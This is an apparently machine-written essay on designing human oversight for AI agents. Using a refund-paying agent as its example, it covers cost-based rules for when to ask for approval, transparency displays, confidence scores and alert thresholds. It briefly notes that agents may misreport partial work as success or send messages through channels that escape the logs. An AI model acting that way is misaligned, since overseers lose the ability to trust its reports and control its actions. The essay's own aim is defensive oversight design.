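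| **Medium:** serious loss, repairable for a limited time | **Show** the evidence for and against. **Control:** enter a different decision. | **Show** the exact action, who it affects and the evidence. **Control:** approve, change or refuse; no answer means no action. | **Show** an alert and the time left. **Control:** hold, cancel or reverse. | **Show** running totals against a cap, and unusual patterns. **Control:** lower the cap, suspend one type of action, reverse. |
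| **High:** severe or irreversible harm | **Show** original evidence that the person can check without the system. **Control:** carry out the action in a separate step. | **Show** the full consequences, including what nobody can undo. **Control:** refuse, or require a second reviewer; no answer means no action. | Suitable only if a person has ample time to check and stop the action. **Show** the live state and whether a stop has worked. **Control:** move to a safe state. | Suitable only if a person would be too slow or would make the result worse, and tests support the limits. **Show** any breach of them. **Control:** set the limits beforehand; stop the system by an independent route. |

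From left to right, the overseer needs less information about individual actions and more about patterns, because they no longer decide each case. Controls for choosing an action give way to controls for limiting, stopping and reversing it. From top to bottom, the evidence becomes more detailed and the system has less permission to continue when nobody responds.

Emergency braking belongs in the bottom right cell because a driver would react too late. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, a working group on autonomous driving described a similar division. A remote overseer handles critical situations that the vehicles escalate, mostly by changing plans such as the route. Each vehicle makes the time-critical decisions itself, and reducing its autonomy would make such a system more dangerous.

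### When asking a person is worth the cost

The table leaves open where the limit for acting alone should lie, but a designer can calculate it for frequent actions with measurable losses. The method originated in Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes a much less dangerous system called LookOut. This program read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

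Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

The same formula, with different utilities, applies to asking and to doing nothing. Each option's expected utility changes linearly with p, and the program chooses the option with the highest value. Asking is usually better than acting when the user does not want the service, but worse when the user does. There are therefore two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

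An overseer's case needs one more quantity. LookOut's uncertainty was about what the user wanted, and the user knew the answer. An overseer who has to judge whether the system has made an error may miss it. Let e be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops) and k the cost of asking. Without a review, the expected loss is e × L. With a review, some errors still get through and the shop pays for the reviewer's time, so the expected cost is e × (1 − c) × L + k. Asking is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

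e × c × L > k.

In words, the system should ask when error probability × loss × catch rate exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a wrong refund is lost in full, and a review costs 1 euro and catches 70% of the agent's errors. For a 40-euro refund, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × 40 = 0.28 euros, so the agent should pay without asking. For a 5,000-euro refund, a review prevents an expected loss of 35 euros, so the agent should ask. The break-even amount is 1 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about 143 euros.

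Even when the system asks a reviewer to approve the 5,000-euro refund, the reviewer misses 30% of errors, which leaves an expected loss of 15 euros. A second reviewer who judged independently and also caught 70% of errors would cut that loss by 10.50 euros and cost 1 euro. The reduction would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors, which is likely if they see the same screen.

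The catch rate depends partly on the interface. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple measure of supervision. For the refund agent, coverage is the share of wrong actions that reach a reviewer, detection is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong, and remediation is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer stops. If every large refund reaches a reviewer who notices 70% of errors, but one in ten refusals fails to stop the payment, the real catch rate is 63% and the break-even amount rises to about 159 euros.

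A poor approval screen therefore makes asking for approval look less worthwhile. If reviewers caught only 10% of errors, the agent would pay refunds of up to 1,000 euros without asking. Improving the screen may be a better response than asking less often. For 5,000-euro refunds, raising the catch rate from 35% to 70% saves an average of 17.50 euros per review. Catch rates can also fall as approval requests become more numerous, so the designer cannot treat each request as independent of the others.

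The cost of asking varies too. Horvitz lowered the utility of an unwanted action when the user was concentrating on something else, and delayed LookOut's offers until the user had probably finished reading. For refunds, the cost should include the customer's wait and the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct refund. If reviewers refuse 2% of correct refunds and each mistake costs 10 euros in complaints, a review costs about 1.20 euros instead of 1 euro, and the break-even amount is about 171 euros.

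Horvitz also describes a third option besides acting and asking, which is to do only part of the task. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A refund agent that is unsure about a claim could prepare the payment without sending it. LookOut's users could set the utilities or enter the thresholds directly. A shop manager would probably find it easier to set an amount in euros than a utility, provided the interface also showed how many requests a day each setting would produce.

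### Where expected loss is not enough

Nobody knows a new agent's error rate at first, but the designer can rearrange the rule to calculate the error rate above which asking is worthwhile, k / (c × L). This is about 3.6% for a 40-euro refund and one in 3,500 for a 5,000-euro refund. By a common approximation, n cases without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. To show that the agent stays below these thresholds, a shop would need about 84 faultless small refunds but 10,500 faultless large ones, all thoroughly checked. It is therefore sensible to require consent at first, relax the requirement for small refunds as evidence accumulates, and keep checking a random sample afterwards.

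The agent's error rate may also be much higher for some groups of cases than on average. An agent that is wrong in 1% of all cases may be wrong in 10% of disputes about damaged goods, which would lower the break-even amount for those disputes to about 14 euros. People may also exploit the limit by making many false claims below it. Thirty-six claims for 140 euros each would total 5,040 euros without triggering a question. The interface should therefore show running totals for each customer and account, and the agent should have to ask when a total passes the limit.

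Rare catastrophic losses are a more serious problem for this rule. Suppose an action could cause a loss of 10 million euros and costs 1 euro to review, with the same 70% catch rate. A review prevents an expected loss of 7 euros if the probability of the loss is one in a million, but only 0.07 euros if it is one in a hundred million, so it is worthwhile only in the first case. Few organisations could tell these two probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on a guess. The rule also gives the same weight to one loss of 10 million euros as to a million losses of 10 euros, although only the first might bankrupt the shop. And a reviewer who sees hundreds of thousands of harmless requests is unlikely to catch the harmful one 70% of the time. A limit on what the agent can pay, delete or send is more dependable here than a review prompt, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the rare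 case.

Some harms have no agreed measure. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act treats risks to fundamental rights on a par with risks to safety, but gives no numeric threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy. Setting one takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis. The rule can also leave out the people affected. If the agent wrongly refuses a 40-euro refund, the customer loses the money, but the shop loses nothing at first.

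Discrimination may not be visible in any single case. In the report by Langer and colleagues, the seminar group on recruitment systems separated risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination, and called for dashboards that combine data on both. If the refund agent refuses customers from one district twice as often as other customers, each refusal may still look reasonable and cost little. The overseer would need to see refusal rates by group and be able to reopen past decisions, which a per-case prompt does not allow.

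Teichmann proposes a different test for such risks, based on the safety principle ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle rules out intolerable risks and leaves broadly acceptable ones mostly alone. Risks in between must be reduced until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the expected-loss rule, under which a precaution isn't worthwhile if it costs even slightly more than it saves. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than ten times the benefit, the shop would have to review even the 40-euro refund, because the review's cost of 1 euro is less than ten times its benefit of 0.28 euros. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. But under ALARP, anyone who wants to leave out a safeguard has to justify doing so, which seems right when the harm falls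 on someone else.

A designer can first mark the actions that the system must never take and those that always need a person, regardless of their expected loss. The expected-loss rule then applies to the remaining actions, where money is a fair measure of the harm.

### Objections to autonomy levels

Some researchers doubt that levels of autonomy are a good way to think about human control. Manheim and Homewood report that in 2024 Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed and accepted several such criticisms, which concerned loss of situation awareness, changes of context, and trust. Manheim and Homewood trace most of these problems to the idea of a single loop that a person is either in or out of. The loop is usually modelled in four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Levels mostly describe who decides and who acts, but the failures tend to arise in orientation, where a person makes sense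 of what they see. For example, two refund agents could be at the same level because both wait for consent before a large payment. If one showed its reviewer the order, the complaint and the account details, while the other showed only an amount and a button, the second reviewer would have little chance of catching an error.

Manheim and Homewood prefer to classify measures as control or oversight. Control consists of operational measures, set up beforehand or applied in real time, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it often works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. In the refund example, a cap in the payment software and an approval prompt are both control, while a weekly review of paid refunds is oversight. The distinction matters because oversight can prevent a failure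 only if it leads to some form of control. For example, an alert about a suspicious payment protects the money only if someone can hold the payment.

The boundary between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also count some real-time monitoring as oversight, and they acknowledge that the distinction can depend on how one defines the system. Quality inspectors on an automated production line oversee it if the system is the line alone, but they are part of its control if the system includes them. An interface usually has to support both functions, so whether a measure works before or after the harm matters more than what it is called.

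Levels are still useful. According to the TrustX framework, the levels of driving automation show that such scales can anchor regulation and industry practice. Parasuraman and colleagues' stages partly address the objection about orientation because they separate the analysis of information from the choice of action. Feng and colleagues partly address the objection about context by proposing a certificate that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew it if the tools or environment changed. However, they acknowledge that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. A level can show an overseer who acts by default, but a designer needs to know more to decide what the screen should contain.

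Under Manheim and Homewood's documentation scheme, the designer records when each measure applies, which risks it addresses, what the person does, what it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The entry for large refunds might state that an employee approves every refund above 143 euros before the shop sends it, to prevent overpayments and payments to the wrong account. This measure would depend on the employee seeing the original order and having time to read it, and it would fail if the employee approved requests without checking. The entry should also record the 1% error rate and 70% catch rate used to set the limit, so that someone can recalculate it when either figure changes.

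## What the overseer needs to see

An employee who approves large refunds needs enough information to recognise a wrong one, but everything on the screen takes time to read. Much of the research on what to show starts from the concept of situation awareness.

### From situation awareness to display content

In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the basic elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. Suppose the refund agent is about to pay 5,000 euros into the wrong account. The employee first perceives the amount and the account number, then realises that the customer paid from a different account, and finally foresees that the shop may not get the money back. A display that only lists the numbers supports the first level. It could support the second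 by marking the mismatch, and the third by showing when the bank will carry out the transfer.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) turns these levels into a model of what an agent's display should contain. The agents it covers are military robots and unmanned vehicles. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The last column of the table applies the model to the refund agent.

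| Level | Content in the model | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Goal, current state, progress, proposed action | Proposes to refund 5,000 euros for a damaged sofa |
| 2. Why | Reasoning, constraints, trade-offs between alternatives | The photo shows a tear; the shop's policy allows a repair or a refund |
| 3. What will happen | Predicted outcome, chance of success, uncertainty | The bank pays at 16:00; nobody has confirmed that the sofa came back |

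Some of this information can be shown graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a display by Kilgore and Voshell for choosing among unmanned vehicles. Vehicles that will arrive sooner have larger icons, and those better suited to the mission have more opaque ones. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle, without collecting arrival times and equipment lists from several places.

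Endsley's levels build on each other, but an interface can omit a level of the transparency model. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The interface can then show the reasons later, when someone has time to read them.

Greater transparency should not always raise trust. If the agent is unreliable, a good display should lower the operator's trust in it. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty information to an agent's interface did not increase operators' trust any further. That result doesn't show whether the display was good or bad, because it doesn't tell us whether operators trusted the agent in the right cases.

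The model is incomplete as a guide to oversight because none of its levels covers what the overseer can do. The review by Saghafian and colleagues cites four questions that a transparent system should let its user ask, the last being how the operator can correct errors. The display for the pending refund should therefore also show that the employee can still hold the payment, and until when.

### When more information helped

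Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked participants to command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence. Performance, trust and perceived usability increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

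This is about the best result a designer could hope for, but the conditions were favourable because people have a strong reason to check an agent that is wrong in three cases out of eight. Refund reviewers whose agent is wrong once in a hundred cases have much less reason to look closely.

Transparency did not help equally in every kind of task. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. They grouped the experiments by what participants had to do:

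- **Responding to proposals (six experiments).** Three found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when they saw more of the agent's workings, and one found no such effect. None found extra workload. Effects on response time were mixed, with one increase, two reductions and one null result.
- **Supervising and taking over when necessary (five experiments).** Most results favoured transparency, with better performance, equal or better situation awareness, and often lower workload.
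- **Monitoring only (six experiments).** The results were unclear. Most of these experiments did not measure performance, because participants had nothing to do except watch.

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, participants monitoring an autonomous robot that accompanies soldiers looked at the display for longer once it included symbols for the robot's motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. In the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the amount of text. These findings are encouraging but not very robust. Twelve of the experiments used students or other non-experts, the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and the measures varied. One experiment found that situation awareness improved on one measure but not on another.

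Some of the studies involve experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. A related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

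Skraaning and Jamieson ran the three most instructive experiments in the review, with licensed operators of nuclear power plants. In the first two, automation controlled individual components, and the transparent version showed the automation's activity next to each component on the operators' normal displays, with further displays for detail. With this version, operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported less workload. Situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, which added only messages about which equipment had failed. It did improve in the second, when spoken messages also gave the cause of the failure.

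The automation in the third experiment was more like today's AI agents. It started up the whole plant from cold, while separate displays showed which part of the sequence it was carrying out, what it had done and what it would do next. With the displays, operators detected fewer deviations and checked less information, and their situation awareness, workload and goal achievement did not change. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The type of automation and the position of the information both changed between the experiments, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Still, a designer has good reason to put information about the refund agent on the screen where employees already see the order, rather than in a separate window.

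Extra information can also be useless because the overseer already knows it. In another experiment in the review, a robot announced what it saw and how it would turn. When it added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision", participants' situation awareness did not improve, probably because they could work out the reason themselves.

### Explanations and wrong advice

For oversight, an explanation has to help people reject the system's wrong proposals, as well as improve their decisions on average. The evidence that explanations help people reject wrong proposals is weaker than the evidence that they improve average decisions. Gaube and colleagues list the limited effectiveness of explanations among the persistent obstacles to oversight, citing Rieger and colleagues (2023) and Cecil and colleagues (2024), among others.

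*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment that separates the two effects. The researchers asked 131 students to choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain could change these values. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other, and then learned whether they had been right.

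Each participant completed half the missions with low transparency and half with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed only the weight the program gave each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each criterion, which conditions it had taken into account, and how these had changed the scores. When the program was wrong, it had either left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and anyone who compared its bar charts with the map and the list of alerts could see the error.

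With more transparency, people accepted more of the correct recommendations, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations. They also made correct decisions faster and reported slightly less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations. In the refund example, reviewers with the fuller display would refuse fewer correct refunds but catch the same share of wrong ones.

Other experiments on the same kind of task had similar results. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that it helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the automation was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. These studies are less favourable to transparency than the three in van de Merwe's review that found improvement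 on both counts. A plausible explanation is that people examine the reasons only when they already expect an error, and otherwise take a detailed display as a sign of competence. If so, explanations will help least with systems that are nearly always right but occasionally make a serious mistake, which is where overseers most need them.

The interface can instead show the evidence for and against each option, without recommending one. For the damaged sofa, the screen could list what supports a refund, a repair and a refusal, and let the employee weigh them. This keeps the person involved in choosing the action, as Onnasch and colleagues recommend when someone may have to take over. It takes more time, so it suits the 5,000-euro refund better than the 40-euro one.

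However, a side-by-side comparison may not be enough. The students with the fuller display could see how both vehicles scored on every criterion, but they accepted as many wrong recommendations as before. The display may have misled them by naming a preferred vehicle and putting a green border around its better scores, and by using scores from the same calculation that had gone wrong. A list of pros and cons written by the refund agent would have the second weakness. If the agent overlooked the record of a returned sofa, it would leave that record out of both columns. The evidence therefore has to include material that the agent did not select.

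### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the system's output is to be correct. In the vehicle experiment, half the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had told them meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, and participants accepted less advice, both right and wrong, when confidence was lower. They also took longer on lower-confidence missions and found them harder. But participants who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not, and a fuller explanation did not make the labels more useful.

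When a person has only two options and no other information, they should follow any advice that is right more than half the time. Advice that is right 60% of the time and advice that is right 90% of the time both meet that standard, so neither label changes the best decision. A person who rejected all the less confident recommendations would have been right only 40% of the time in those missions.

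By contrast, confidence information did help in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. Pilots had to deal with ice forming on the aircraft, and those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, and low-confidence advice only 25%. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a fairly good rule, although it meant also rejecting the quarter that was right.

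A confidence score can help an overseer choose what to check even when it does not change the best decision. In the vehicle experiment, the two labels appeared equally often, so about 40 of the program's 50 errors fell among the 100 less confident recommendations. An overseer with time to check only 100 of the 200 missions would have examined about 40 errors by choosing those, compared with 25 by choosing at random. The refund shop could likewise use scores to decide which payments reviewers see. The scores would have to be valid, meaning that the agent is right about 60% of the time when its score is 60%. To learn how often an agent is right when it says it is "fairly sure", someone has to compare many such statements with the results.

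The form of the score also matters, though the research does not point to one best design. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that numerical probabilities confuse people, and recommend ranges and graphics instead. They cite work on automated air traffic control in which Bass and colleagues drew the uncertainty around each aircraft's speed and heading. This was more effective than showing a single probability, whether or not the logic behind the probability was also shown. Adding an overlay of projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy. Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to mark how reliable each piece of information behind a recommendation was. With these colours, performance fell less when the task became demanding. In the refund agent's interface, an employee could see which fact to check from a red mark beside "delivery record, 30 days old",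 but not from "82% confident".

One of Chen and colleagues' recommendations does not transfer well to oversight. They advise showing military users the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when they think in terms of losses. But overseers need to spot failures, which success rates make hard to see. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although it means one failure in 100 instead of one in 20. For an overseer, "wrong in 1 of 20 similar cases" is probably clearer than "95% success".

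### What to show for an AI agent

The experiments above concerned vehicles, robots and power plants, so any list of what the overseer of a software agent needs to see is a judgment, not an experimental finding. A useful starting point is the goal-plan-execution gap described in Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can fail at either step. It may misread the instruction, assume something false, lose track of information, or fail when it uses a tool. It can also appear to succeed when it has only partly done the task, for example by cutting a corner. An overseer therefore needs to see the goal, the plan and the actions separately, since a sensible plan may still serve the wrong goal.

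The table lists eight items for the pending refund. For each one, the last column gives a source that does not depend on what the agent reports.

| Item | What the display could show | Source other than the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | The agent's version of the goal, its steps, and any steps it has added or dropped | The instruction as the shop wrote it |
| **Current step** | "Checking the delivery", with the time of the last result | Log of the tools the agent has used |
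| **Pending action** | "Pay refund": waiting for consent until 15:00 | The request waiting in the payment software |
| **Exact change** | 5,000 euros to the account ending 4471; the customer paid from the one ending 0928 | Order and payment records |
| **Data touched** | Order and address read; nothing sent outside the shop | Access log and outgoing mail |
| **Permissions held** | Can pay refunds with consent and write to customers; cannot close accounts | Access settings |
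| **Spending** | 2,310 euros refunded today, of a cap of 10,000; cost of running the agent | Payment ledger and bills |
| **Uncertainty** | No proof of return found; 1 in 10 past decisions on damaged goods was wrong | Results of checked cases |

The agent's version of the goal belongs next to the original instruction, where a misreading is easiest to notice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) proposes extending the transparency model so that the human understands the agent and the agent understands the human. Showing the agent's version of the goal is a simple way to check whether it has understood the employee. If the employee asked it to "settle the complaint" and the agent's goal reads "refund the full price", the employee can correct it before the refund is issued.

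A description of a pending action often omits the detail that makes it wrong. "Update customer details" could mean correcting a misspelt street or replacing the bank account. The display should therefore show the exact change, with the old and new values side by side and the difference marked. For a change to a document or program, it should show the added and deleted lines, and for a message, the full text and every recipient.

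The overseer needs to see what data the agent has already touched and what its permissions allow it to do next. An agent that has read a customer's medical reason for returning a mattress, and that can also send email, could disclose that information even if its current plan does not involve writing to anyone. Neither fact would look alarming if listed separately, so the display could mark any sensitive record that the agent has read while it is able to send data outside the shop.

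Showing all eight items in full for every refund would probably repeat the problem of the text-heavy displays. The interface could first show the pending action, the exact change and the main uncertainty, and let the employee open the rest when needed. It should also show any other item at the start if it contains something unusual, such as a step the agent added after the employee approved the plan.

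### The agent's account and an independent record

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out when the control system signaled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only the command, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted. A sensor in the pipe beyond the valve showed high temperatures, but the valve had leaked before, and the operators did not conclude that it was open.

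An AI agent's report of its own work can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent requests a refund, the payment software accepts the request, and the agent reports that the customer has been paid. If the bank then rejects the transfer, the report stays on the screen even though the customer has no money. The display should therefore show whether a refund has been requested, accepted by the payment software or completed by the bank. If no confirmation arrives, it should show the result as unknown.

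The lamp had a fixed connection to the command signal, so an engineer could work out exactly what it meant. An agent built on a language model composes its account in words, and that account can contain the same mistake as the work. An agent that has confused two customers will describe the refund in terms of the wrong customer, and the description will be internally consistent. Asking for more detail would produce more text based on the same confusion.

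The overseer therefore needs a second record that comes from the systems the agent acts on, such as the payment ledger, the mail server and the access log. The agent must not be able to edit this record or choose what goes into it. The agent's own account is still worth showing, because a payment log does not record why the agent made each payment. The two are most useful side by side, where the overseer can see, for example, that the agent reported sending one message but the mail server sent three.

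Placing a system's account beside an independent record does not guarantee that anyone will compare them. In the experiment with unmanned vehicles, the map and the alerts served as an independent record. When the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map still showed it but the program's chart did not. Even so, participants rejected no more wrong recommendations than before. At Three Mile Island, the temperature reading was also available but did not settle the question. Where software can compare the account with the record, the interface should do so and mark any mismatch, so that the overseer only has to judge what it means. Software can compare account numbers, amounts, recipients and file changes quite easily, but it is much less able to tell whether a photo shows the sofa the customer bought.

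An independent record covers only the actions that pass through the systems that keep it, so an agent with a second way to send messages could send some that never appear in the mail log. Even an accurate record may not reveal a mistake. If an agent pays the wrong account, the ledger will show the payment correctly, and the overseer can tell that the account is wrong only by checking the original order.

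### Adjusting the content to risk and autonomy

As an agent gains autonomy, the overseer's attention shifts from single actions to patterns, and the importance of the eight items changes. The pending action and the exact change matter most when the agent waits for consent. Permissions and spending matter more when it pays small refunds by itself, because they show how much it could do and has done between checks. Uncertainty becomes an error rate across hundreds of checked cases instead of a doubt about one sofa. The plan is useful at both low and high autonomy, but when autonomy is high, the overseer mainly needs to know when the plan changes.

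Greater risk calls for stronger evidence, but not necessarily more of it. For a 5,000-euro refund, the employee should see the original order, the proof of return and both account numbers. A longer explanation from the agent would not adequately replace any of these. When harm could occur quickly, the display should show less. If the employee has only ten seconds to hold a payment, the display should show the action, its consequence and the control, and leave the reasons for later.

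For frequent actions, the expected-loss rule from the refund example can help decide whether an extra item is worth its place. Let the item raise the catch rate by Δc and the cost of a review by Δk. With error probability e and loss L, it is worth showing when

e × Δc × L > Δk.

Suppose showing the carrier's proof of return adds 0.50 euros of reviewer time per refund and raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%. With an error rate of 1%, showing the proof pays for itself when 0.01 × 0.1 × L is more than 0.50, or for refunds above 500 euros. Below that, the shop could put the proof behind a link.

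An explanation saves much less if it makes reviewers accept more correct refunds without catching more wrong ones, a pattern similar to that in the vehicle experiment. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of correct refunds and each wrong refusal costs 10 euros, the best possible explanation saves about 0.20 euros per review. If a review costs 1 euro, the explanation is worth showing only if it adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's time or speeds up the decision, as happened with the students.

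## Alerts, escalation and how much one person can watch

A good display of a single refund helps only an employee who is already looking at it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, including emails, order checks and payments, nobody can check them all, so software has to alert employees to the ones that need attention. Whether this works depends on how often the alerts are right and how many one person can handle.

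### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people or machines tell a signal from background noise, and it sorts their decisions into four outcomes. An alert is a hit if the action is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. When there is no alert, the outcome is a miss if the action is harmful and a correct rejection if it is harmless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

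The theory separates two quantities that a single score would combine. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how different harmful and harmless actions look to the overseer. It can be calculated as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, or threshold, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before reacting.

The two need different remedies. Reviewers who cannot tell a wrong refund from a right one need better evidence on the screen. Those who can, but rarely refuse a refund, may have too high a threshold for refusing, perhaps because it means more work. The confidence labels in the experiment with unmanned vehicles seem mainly to have moved the threshold, since they affected responses to right and wrong advice alike.

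*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, describes two ways a long record of the steps behind a recommendation could affect them. It could make errors harder to recognise, lowering the overseer's sensitivity, or it could make the overseer more suspicious, lowering its threshold for rejecting. A more suspicious overseer would catch more errors but also reject more sound work, so a higher catch rate alone does not show that a display has helped anyone recognise errors better.

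Overall accuracy is an especially poor measure when harm is rare. If 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time.

### Watching for rare events

Without alerts, an overseer would have to watch the agent's work directly, which people are bad at. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem because radar operators were missing targets. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and were asked to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In a two-hour session, they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

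Gaube and colleagues, citing work by Klein and Feltmate, also conclude that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance. They add that productivity targets can worsen the problem by rewarding people for accepting the system's outputs quickly.

Mackworth's task was much duller than reading customer complaints, so the half-hour figure may not apply to refund reviewers. But his participants saw a signal every few minutes, while an overseer may wait weeks for a serious fault. It would be unwise to count a live feed as a safeguard just because someone sits in front of it all day. Overseers would probably do better with short turns at watching, mixed with work that requires decisions, and software that alerts them when something needs attention.

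### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a day with 10 harmful actions among 10,000, it produces these results:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **10 harmful actions** | 9 | 1 |
| **9,990 harmless actions** | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts are real, or about 4%. The detector is fairly good, but there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alerts a day, and about 47% of all alerts would be real.

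An employee who finds nothing wrong in 24 of every 25 alerts will probably start to check less carefully. The interface can help by showing how often alerts of the same kind have been right, so that the employee knows to expect a low rate. It should also show what triggered the alert, so that the employee can dismiss a false alarm in, say, ten seconds rather than five minutes.

### Where to set the threshold

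Setting a stricter threshold can lower a detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, but the detector will then miss more harmful actions. Suppose it gives each action a risk score, and the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two normal curves of equal width. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.3. Raising its threshold until only 0.1% of harmless actions set it off would cut the hit rate to about 60%. To keep catching 90% of harmful actions at that false-alarm rate, the shop would need a better detector, with a d′ of about 4.4.

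The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, M the loss from missing a harmful action and F the cost of a false alert. If the overseer can prevent the loss, an alert is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false alert costs 1 euro and a miss costs 99 euros, the system should raise an alert whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. If a miss costs 9,999 euros, that threshold drops to 0.01%. The table shows the best threshold for the same detector at different costs. The last column assumes each alert takes two minutes to review.

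| Cost of a miss compared with a false alert | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.1 | 12 | 35% | 35 minutes |
| 100 times | 8.4 | 92 | 8% | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 times | 9.5 | 477 | 2% | 16 hours |
| 10,000 times | 9.9 | 1,641 | 0.6% | 55 hours |

The original setting, with 200 false alerts, would be best if a miss cost about 280 times as much as a false alert. Because the cost of a miss varies between actions, a single threshold for all the agent's actions will be wrong for some of them. A change of bank details should trigger an alert on much weaker evidence than a 40-euro refund.

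The formula does not account for how much time the overseer has. The last row requires about seven people working eight hours each. A shop with one reviewer could not get the benefit by lowering the threshold, because the reviewer would rush and the catch rate would fall. When the best threshold produces more alerts than people can handle, the shop can improve the detector, run a second automatic check on the flagged actions, or block the most dangerous kind of action.

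### Alarm limits from process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have had to manage excessive alarms for decades. Chemical Engineering reports that rates of thousands a day are common in the industry, far more than people can handle. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, and the standard ISA-18.2 followed ten years later. According to ABB, which makes control systems, the guide starts from how much information an operator can process. It gives these indicators for a well-run plant:

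- **Normal operation:** fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, averaged over a long period.
- **After a major upset:** fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes.
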